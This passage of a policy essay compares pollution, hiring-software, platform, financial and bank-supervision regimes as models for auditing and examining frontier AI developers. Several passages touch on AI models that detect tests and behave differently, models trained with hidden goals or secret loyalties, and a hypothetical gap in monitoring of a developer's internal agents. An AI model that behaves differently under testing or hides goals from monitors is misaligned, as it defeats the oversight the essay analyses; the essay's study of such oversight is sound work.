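Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. One common measure of organic pollution in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The size of the average fall also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the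 fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Both groups of plants had the same legal duty to be audited, so the trial does not measure the effect of making audits compulsory. It shows that false reporting can be routine under a mandate, and that changing the auditors' incentives can greatly reduce it. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, although that comparison was not randomised.

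The changes probably reinforced each other, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor extra business worth *G*, and the auditor has a probability *q* of being caught and would lose *L* if it were. Leniency is then profitable whenever *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *q* is 20% and losing its certificate would cost an auditor $2 million, leniency is profitable if it brings in more than $400,000. Random assignment lowers *G*, because a plant cannot reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Re-checking raises *q*, and a profitable fee raises *L* by giving the auditor more to lose. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument without the algebra, noting for instance that re-checks alone would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor new clients.

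Illinois' law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose its auditor. In that respect they resemble Gujarat's old system, which also had certified auditors and penalties for false reports. A government could assign AI auditors at random, but re-checking their work would be harder than re-checking a pollution reading. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. If a second team finds a dangerous ability in Larkspur's model that the first team missed, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may just have been better at getting the model to show it.

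The regulator in Gujarat also acted on what it learned. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten plants, and it saved its harshest penalties for those far above the limits. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. If the regulator had ignored the reports, accurate audits would have given those plants much less reason to clean up. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

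### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, is closer in subject to AI auditing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The auditor calculates how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

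Local Law 144 does not set a ratio at which the software fails. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and fully comply, even though a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment practice, known as the four-fifths rule.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. With some follow-up by the researchers, they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13, with 11 employers having both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the search took place within a few months of the law taking effect, so a broader sample or a later search could give different figures.

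The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and reach different answers about whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how much weight either gives it. A missing report could mean that the employer is breaking the law, doesn't use such software, or has decided that the law does not cover its use. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

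Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for audits and then not posted them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Employers may have published mainly the favourable audits, though the researchers could not prove it. A duty to publish therefore does not stop reports from being suppressed if outsiders cannot tell who has the duty.

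The published audits also had weaknesses. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 that they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked data on applicants' sex or race, combined data in unclear ways, or used measures that did not reflect how employers used the software. Missing data can change the result. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If another 25 applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women who did not advance, the true ratio is 0.67. After allowing for such missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could break the four-fifths rule.

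These weaknesses came partly from the law. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions in practice.

Enforcement was weak too. The city department relied on complaints, but applicants could seldom know they had grounds to complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies'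 published audits, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that avoided the software altogether, even without enforcement. One company in the Null Compliance survey said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to measure bias in the human decisions that replace the software.

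For AI developers, the problem of scope is easier to fix than the others, because thresholds based on revenue or computing power leave a company less room to decide that a law does not apply to it. The lack of a failing grade is harder to fix. New York chose not to set one even though the four-fifths rule was available, and there is no agreed equivalent of that rule for dangerous capabilities.

### Large online platforms in Europe

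Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually an accounting or consulting firm. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

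Unlike New York's law, the Act requires the auditor to give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the European Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion about any single duty makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. It must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can also run its own investigations and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

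The first reports came out in late 2024, and some of them contained negative conclusions about the platforms that had paid for them, so payment by the client doesn't always produce a clean report. But because the overall grade is strict, a platform with one small failure gets the same "negative" as one with many serious failures, and readers have to study the conclusions on each duty to tell them apart.

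Some criteria are also vaguer than others. An auditor can easily check whether a platform keeps a public archive of its advertisements. It is much harder to judge whether the platform's measures against risks to elections or public health are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. Two auditors could apply different benchmarks to that duty, so positive opinions about different platforms are hard to compare. An auditor may also check only that the platform wrote a risk assessment and followed its own process. An adequacy assessment of an AI developer would have the same difficulty, because "acceptable" catastrophic risk is at least as vague.

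### Enron and the regulation of financial auditors

Financial auditing is much older than any of these systems and has also failed badly. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses from investors. The law required Enron, as a listed company, to have its accounts audited, and Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved them. Andersen also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

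Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine them.

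The company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. As of 2013, they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Under the reformed system, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest accounting firms, the figure was 20% in 2024. Accounts can be correct even if the auditor did too little to check them, so these rates do not measure how many companies published false accounts. The PCAOB also picks many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

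Even so, the figures give reason to doubt that a new AI auditing profession will quickly do reliable work. Financial auditors have detailed standards, long training and a regulator that can end their careers, yet inspectors still often find that they signed off on audits without enough evidence. But the public knows this only because inspectors check the audits, and no one could calculate a similar rate for evaluations of AI models today.

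### How the systems compare

The main differences are in who controls the auditor and what happens to the result:

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What counts as failing | Who checks the auditor's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Fixed pollution limits | The regulator, with very little checking in practice |
| Gujarat, trial rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Fixed pollution limits | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
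| New York City | The employer | The employer | Nothing | A city department, which missed most of the potential problems |
| Large platforms in the EU | The platform | The platform | Breach of a duty in the Act, some of them vague | The Commission, if it investigates the platform |
| US listed companies since 2002 | A committee of independent directors | The company | Material errors in the accounts | The PCAOB |

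Only the Gujarat trial compared two sets of rules directly, and both were compulsory, so none of this evidence isolates the effect of a mandate. The evidence does count against the claim that compulsion makes an assessment trustworthy, because auditors in Gujarat falsified readings in court-ordered audits and Andersen approved Enron's accounts in audits required by law.

Illinois will not provide a clean test of an AI mandate either, because its law will apply to nearly all of the leading developers at once, leaving researchers few similar companies to compare them with.

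### Reasons to require AI audits now

Koivula and Tlaie want AI to have institutions like Germany's TÜV inspection organisations before its first catastrophe, which could be far worse than the steam boiler explosion that led to the first TÜV. The boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first TÜV.

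The boiler story supports building institutions early, but it is weaker support for compulsion, because the business owners acted without being forced to. They also had a strong interest in keeping their own boilers from exploding. An AI developer would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe involving its model, so it has less reason to pay for enough inspection. That difference is a better argument for a law than the boiler story is.

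Another reason is that a law can take the choice of auditor away from the developer, as the Gujarat trial did. Developers could in principle give up this choice voluntarily by paying into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors, as Koivula and Tlaie propose. Assessors would also have to rotate after a set period. They estimate that the largest companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million each if every company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. But a developer that disliked its assessor could stop contributing, unless a law or a binding contract prevented it. Under a voluntary fund, assessors would therefore no longer depend on a single client, but the fund would still depend on the companies as a group.

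Supporters of a mandate can also argue that it would create the demand an auditing profession needs. Few people will train as AI auditors, and few firms will invest in secure facilities, if a handful of developers can end the work whenever they like. Local Law 144 created a market for auditors of hiring software, but demand alone did not produce good audits, because employers needed only a document that satisfied the law.

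Other incentives could raise demand for audits without a general mandate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, particularly for health and defence, and clarify whether insurance covers AI risks. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. They admit this is difficult, because insurers are used to localised accidents and an AI failure could cause losses around the world at once. They think strong liability laws would also be needed, so this alternative still depends on legislation.

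### Reasons to wait

The most serious objection to a mandate is that the tests are immature. A law passed now might require a poor measure for years, and companies would then work to satisfy it. Local Law 144 is an example of this risk, since its impact ratio does not cover age or disability. A law that required developers to report one score for "dangerous capability" could do more harm, especially if models detected that they were being tested.

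But an auditor can answer many questions about an AI developer without a mature science of evaluation. An auditor can already check whether Larkspur ran the tests it promised, whether the public model is the one it tested, and whether anyone switched off the monitoring of its internal agents. Financial records and access logs would be enough for some of this. The objection therefore counts mainly against requiring a verdict on whether a model is safe. Under a law limited to questions of fact, a developer could still pass by promising little, which is the usual weakness of a compliance audit.

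The shortage of qualified auditors is another reason to delay a mandate. If a law sets a deadline before there are enough of them, developers will hire whoever is available. Gujarat's cheap audits show that auditors can compete by doing less work when clients need a report more than accurate findings. An AI developer might hire a general consultancy that spends a week reviewing its documents and has nobody who can test a model.

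A mandate for frontier developers would cover only a few companies, so the shortage of auditors would be easier to manage than if it covered thousands of factories or employers. A regulator could also set a minimum amount of work or a fixed fee, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The shortage may last until someone has a firm reason to train more auditors, so delaying a mandate could prolong it. A law that leaves time before the first audits, as the one in Illinois does, is a reasonable compromise if someone checks what the new auditors can do before they start.

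Critics also worry about box-ticking, in which auditors confirm that documents exist without checking whether anyone is safer. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, list this among the most urgent problems. They want auditors to be free to choose their methods and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. They propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms.

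When auditors choose their own methods, two of them may examine similar companies in different ways and reach conclusions that nobody can compare. New York's fixed formula avoids this, but the resulting numbers are weak evidence of whether an employer treats applicants fairly. The Gujarat trial addressed the problem by re-measuring a sample of the results and paying auditors for accuracy. An AI regulator could do something similar for factual findings by sending a second team to check, say, one in five. It could not yet check a judgement that a model's risks are acceptable in this way, because it would have no accurate answer to compare the judgement with.

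This suggests introducing a mandate in stages. A law could now require audits that check facts, with auditors whom the developer does not choose and a public body that re-checks their work. It could later require auditors to judge whether a developer's promises are adequate, once different teams examining the same model usually reach the same answer. Until then, developers would have to answer for their promises, but the public would not know whether those promises were enough.

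## Supervision on the model of bank examiners

Nobody can list in advance everything that would make a bank unsafe, so governments employ examiners who go into banks, judge how well they manage their risks, and can order them to change. Nobody can yet write such a list for AI developers either, and several people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have cited bank supervision as a precedent for frontier AI. No government appears to have AI examiners of this kind yet.

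### What a bank examiner does

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, the Federal Reserve covers bank holding companies and some state banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers most other state banks. Federal law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot refuse the visit or pick a different examiner. Most banks have a full on-site examination at least once a year, though small, healthy ones can go 18 months without one.

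Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argues in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need 'close supervision'") that AI developers should be supervised the way the largest banks are. Teams of examiners work at those banks all year round. They meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations to judge whether each bank's leaders manage risk competently, not just whether the paperwork is complete.

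Examiners grade a bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall grade. The Federal Reserve has a separate grading system for the largest holding companies. A bad grade can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from buying other banks.

When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a written demand called a "matter requiring attention", and the bank has to say how and when it will fix the problem. If the bank doesn't fix it, or if the problem is serious enough, the agency can issue a formal order to stop an unsafe practice, impose fines, or ban an executive from banking. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which would normally put it out of business.

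The agencies publish most formal orders but keep grades and most findings confidential, and a bank may not publish its own grade, even a good one. Secrecy helps prevent a bad grade from starting a run on the bank, and it makes bankers more willing to speak openly to examiners. Only the second reason clearly applies to AI, since a developer has no depositors who could all withdraw their money at once. AI supervision would have other reasons for secrecy, such as a security hole that the developer hasn't yet closed.

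### How examining differs from auditing

On 24 February 2023 the accounting firm KPMG gave a clean opinion on the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company. The bank failed on 10 March. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money once they realised this. The accounts disclosed the fall in value, but accounting rules let the bank leave much of it out of its reported profits. A bank can clearly publish accurate accounts and still be unsound, though people still argue about whether KPMG should have warned of the danger.

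An examiner assesses a company's soundness, meaning whether it is likely to get into serious trouble, and reports to an agency that can act on the findings. The state employs the examiner, and the company has no say in the appointment. This differs from an audit, which checks whether a company's statements or practices meet set criteria and is written for people outside the company, such as shareholders.

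An examination does well on three of the seven conditions for an audit: independence, access and accountability. It does worse on criteria, because "unsafe or unsound" leaves much to the examiner's judgement, and its report is not made public. Depositors rely on the agency to act on the report, which works as long as they trust the agency. A customer deciding whether to buy access to an AI model would get little from a secret examination, so a developer with examiners in its offices could still have good reason to commission an audit, as large banks do.

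### One fault, found by three people

Suppose Larkspur's AI agents take 2 million actions a day inside the company, and Larkspur has promised in its safety framework to monitor at least 95% of them. Because of a coding error, the monitoring system skips the 240,000 actions a day (12%) that the agents take through one software tool. Nobody at Larkspur has noticed the error in five months.

An outside evaluator working at Larkspur under contract finds the gap while trying to break the monitoring system. She tells the engineers, recommends a fix, and describes the gap in her report as far as the contract allows. Larkspur will probably fix the gap, because it has no reason to want a broken monitor. But Larkspur can postpone the fix if it would slow down a product launch, and the evaluator may have left by then.

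An auditor compares the 88% of actions that Larkspur monitors with the 95% it promised, and concludes that the company is breaking its own framework. Readers of the auditor's report learn this from someone who has no stake in the answer. If Larkspur had promised only 85%, an auditor checking compliance would have passed it, even though the same 240,000 actions a day would have gone unmonitored.

An examiner can act in either case. He orders Larkspur to close the gap within 30 days and to stop the agents using the tool until it has done so. He also asks why nobody noticed for five months, since the cause may be worse than a coding error. If Larkspur misses the deadline, his agency can fine it. He can also check whether rival developers have the same gap, because his agency examines them too. The public may not hear about any of this.

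| | Evaluator under contract | Auditor | Examiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can Larkspur keep them out? | Yes | Yes, unless a law requires an audit | No |
| What do they judge? | Whatever the contract covers | Whether Larkspur meets the criteria | Whether Larkspur manages its risks soundly |
| What can they do about the gap? | Recommend a fix | Report a failure, if it breaks a criterion | Order a fix and limit the agents meanwhile |
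| Who learns of it? | Larkspur, and the public as far as the contract allows | Larkspur and the users of the report | Larkspur and the agency, and the public if there is a formal order |
| Who checks the fix? | The evaluator, if Larkspur invites her back | The next auditor | The examiner |

### How well bank supervision works

The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had every power listed in the last column, and the bank still failed. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found in April 2023 that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding about them until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's grade for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. According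 to the review, supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and didn't make it fix known problems quickly enough.

This is evidence against the view that AI evaluation mainly lacks legal power. The examiners could have ordered changes much earlier, but they kept gathering evidence while the danger grew faster than their procedures allowed them to act. AI developers change faster than banks do, so an AI examiner who needed two years to turn a concern into an order would be close to useless.

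Capture is the other well-known weakness. An examiner who spends years in a bank's offices may start to see things as the bankers do, or want a job there. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had not seen the financial crisis coming. He interviewed about two dozen staff and reported that they were too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up. One of them said capture set in within weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life broadcast parts of the recordings in 2014, and in some, her superiors seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account.

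These testimonies can't show how common capture is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to an experiment. Many American state banks are examined by a federal agency and a state agency in turn, on a fixed schedule, so the study could compare how the two grade the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' grades about twice as often as state examiners did. This shows that a grade can depend a good deal on which agency gives it, though the study compares leniency across agencies and doesn't single out resident examiners.

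There is also evidence that examinations reduce risk-taking. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its staff, so examinations became rarer for reasons unrelated to the institutions' behavior. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that those institutions then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. Examinations may therefore prevent a lot of trouble even when examiners miss things.

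Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes spotted a danger and done too little about it, and that pressure from the banks can lead them to misjudge risks. He wants AI examiners to rotate between companies. The OCC limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes suggests three for AI because the technology changes so quickly. But an examiner may need much of the first year to understand how a developer's systems work, and would then be really useful for only about two years.

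American bank supervision has itself been changing. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal findings mostly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. It also announced plans to cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026, and in November 2025 it made it easier for large banks with one weak grade to count as "well managed". Supporters of these changes think examiners at banks like Silicon Valley Bank wrote up so many minor faults that they lost sight of the serious ones. Critics think the examiners were too timid and that the changes will make examiners more so.

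An AI examiner could follow the same advice only to a limited extent. A bank's worst risks often appear as numbers on its balance sheet, but much of the evidence about an AI developer's risks comes from its procedures, such as who reads the monitoring system's alarms and what they do next.

### Proposals to use the model for AI

In May 2026 two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School wrote that bank supervision "offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs", according to *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks their article. They argued that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval" and that AI developers are similar. Industry fees would fund the AI supervisor they proposed. The president would appoint its leaders with the Senate's consent and could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection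 from daily politics.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder reported that he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, so that AI models would pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do. By September, in his essay on pacing the frontier, he was citing bank supervision as a precedent, according to Hughes. He wrote that developers should work with government to "formalize the idea of permanent embedded evaluators", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

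The comparisons with aircraft inspectors and bank examiners suit different dangers. An aircraft inspector can approve a design because airlines will fly the same design for decades. The bank comparison better suits the dangers that arise during the months when a developer's own staff use a model, which an inspection before release does not address. This summer's incidents happened while developers were testing their models.

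Amodei's second essay, in November, combined the two. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), it proposed that government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Under the proposal, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release or its internal training and use. This would give the state a bank examiner's power to order changes, but the people sent to the developer's offices might still work for a private firm.

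Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for less. It would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which is closer to hiring an auditor. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reads it as setting an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a company's model. If an agency could hardly ever use that power, its examiners would have little more than persuasion.

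Hughes's proposal follows bank supervision most closely. Congress would create an agency, perhaps called an office of AI supervision, with a team at each frontier developer from the earliest stages of a model's design. The teams would also run stress tests, much as the Federal Reserve tests each year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. Each developer would face scenarios it had not seen beforehand and would have to show that its staff could override or shut down its AI systems if they gained control of, say, an electricity grid.

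Hughes values the Fed's practice of withholding its scenarios until the test, so that banks can't rehearse. The Fed has been moving toward disclosure, and in October 2025 it asked for public comment on its models and planned scenarios. Surprise would matter more for AI than for banks, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Hot Air and The American Conservative both argue that Amodei's plans would serve Anthropic, because small companies would struggle with rules that a rich one can afford and because the evaluators might have ties to Anthropic or its funders. The risk of such ties is a fair objection to private evaluators and a reason to prefer government examiners, whom the company can't choose, provided that the agency has strict rules about hiring from the industry. The burden on small companies counts against any expensive regime, although examiners could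 be limited to the few largest developers, as resident bank examiners are limited to the largest banks.

### Government review in the United States and Europe

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the newsletter Amuse on X, which cites the Washington Examiner. The FRONTIER Act would give the equivalent work to licensed private verifiers. Gottheimer's review would put government employees in charge, as in bank supervision, but a single review before release would not by itself keep any of them at the developer afterwards.

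The Trump administration has considered several ways to vet AI models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 it was considering a working group of officials and executives to plan early access to new models. Under one option, the National Security Agency and other security officials would have overseen the reviews, but a review would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The executive order in June then set up voluntary reviews.

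The government nevertheless imposed export controls that same month, which led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. OpenAI made significant changes to Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies said the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems its officials had identified. This gives the companies themselves a good reason to favor supervision. An official whose only tool is an export ban will either do nothing or do too much, whereas an examiner could send a letter setting a deadline to fix the problem.

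By July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for a new AI regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. It writes their rules, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. The AI version would also report to the SEC and let the industry help set safety standards. Eastland and Cook reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it.

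There is no sign that the administration has adopted this model. In late September Trump instead presented his voluntary accord and praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. No American official currently has a standing right to enter an AI developer and examine how it manages catastrophic risk.

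The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself if these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by alerting the Office. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access. After the evaluation, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it.

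This covers much of what an examiner can do, but it doesn't include routine examination. The AI Office investigates when it has a reason to, whereas bank examiners are present even when nobody suspects a problem. Larkspur's monitoring gap would give the Office no reason to investigate, since nobody at Larkspur knows about it. The Act also deals mainly with models that a company puts on the market, so it may not cover a model that only the company's own staff use.

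### Public and private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares who develops the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tend to do more of this work where the risks are severe and poorly understood, checking is expensive, and the information is sensitive. Private firms do more where tests are standard and there are many things to test. For example, no agency could examine every radio device on sale, and a faulty one does limited harm.

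Stein and colleagues therefore propose that government bodies, or experts they appoint, carry out the AI tests that need gray-box or white-box access and concern critical risks such as biological weapons. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's governance, security and scores on standard benchmarks. The study helps show how the choice between public and private examiners depends on the kind of test, but it describes existing arrangements and does not measure whether they work. Aviation regulators, for example, may be closely involved in inspections because that makes flying safer, or partly because of how the agencies happened to develop.

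Government would need far more people than it has. Stein and colleagues think that examining a developer for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, and that the United States or the EU might need hundreds in total. An agency that simultaneously examined five developers for four threats each would need 240 auditors if each examination took a dozen. If each auditor cost $250,000 a year, the annual bill would be $60 million, six times the entire budget of the American centre that now tests models.

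Even that salary might not be enough. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that neither universities nor governments can match. Bank regulators such as the OCC ease the problem by funding themselves with fees from the banks they examine. These fees threaten independence less than an auditor's fee does, because a bank can't withhold the money over a bad rating. The Wharton professors want AI supervision funded the same way.

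Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, would rather build up private assessors. They argue that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that a legal requirement would create a market to attract more. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit behind the idea of licensed verifiers. Hughes answers that letting a company hire its own assessor brings back the conflict of interest that discredited credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad securities for the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis.

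Amuse on X warns that any gatekeeper could cause delays. A start-up may run out of money during a nine-month wait for an assessor that a large company can survive. It suggests publishing waiting times, giving written reasons for every rejection, and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Public examiners could adopt the first two ideas fairly easily. But developers would have no competing examiner to take their evidence to, so the courts would have to protect them from unreasonable examiners.

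The Wharton professors see confidentiality as an advantage of supervision, because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely disclose to the public. A Plebe's Site replies that the federal government is bad at keeping out Chinese spies and that its employees leak. An agency holding the secrets of every frontier developer would be a tempting target for theft. The government would hold less sensitive material if examiners read it on the developer's own machines, as embedded evaluators already do.

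Political pressure is harder to prevent through institutional design. The Next Web reported that an official was removed in connection with the American model-testing programme, reportedly because of his ties to a company the administration was fighting. If a government treats such ties as disloyalty, it will have few experts to hire.

A government may also not want to find certain faults. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, discuss models with a "secret loyalty", which someone has trained to favour a particular person or group whenever they can. Officials have good reason to look for loyalty to the developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for loyalty to the president. Because the executive branch buys the companies' models, licenses exports of the chips they need, and decides whether to bring antitrust cases against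 them, a company might slant its model in the president's favour without being asked.

Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress, with a legal right to test the models that government offices use. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although a Congress run by the president's party might not look very hard either. The team also couldn't be a full examiner, because under the US Constitution Congress's own agencies can investigate and report but can't enforce the law. Someone in the executive branch would have to order a company to fix anything.

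Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to test the models sold to the public. They also cite an experiment in which auditors searched a model for a goal that researchers had hidden in it. Those with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only query the model did not. Researchers testing a public model would mostly be limited to queries too, so their tests could build a useful habit of outside checking but would be weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

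### Why an embedded evaluator is not an examiner

An embedded evaluator and a bank examiner can both spend their days reading internal documents and asking staff difficult questions. Amodei's phrase "employee-like access" describes what the evaluator can see. That access gives the evaluator no more authority than an employee has, and managers can overrule employees.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions. When METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, it could tell Anthropic and, within the terms they had agreed, the public, but it could not have made Anthropic switch off the affected agents. No one outside OpenAI has verified its fixes to its own monitoring, whereas a bank examiner would check a fix before closing the finding.

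The evaluator also needs the developer's consent at every step. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and finds the arrangement expensive and annoying. Banks presumably also find examinations annoying, but a national bank can't restrict an examiner's access for that reason.

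The evaluator has one advantage over the bank examiner, which is more freedom to publish criticism. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, while a bank examiner who published a critical finding would be breaking the rules. If a government gave embedded evaluators the powers of bank examiners but also imposed the same secrecy, the public might learn less than it does now.

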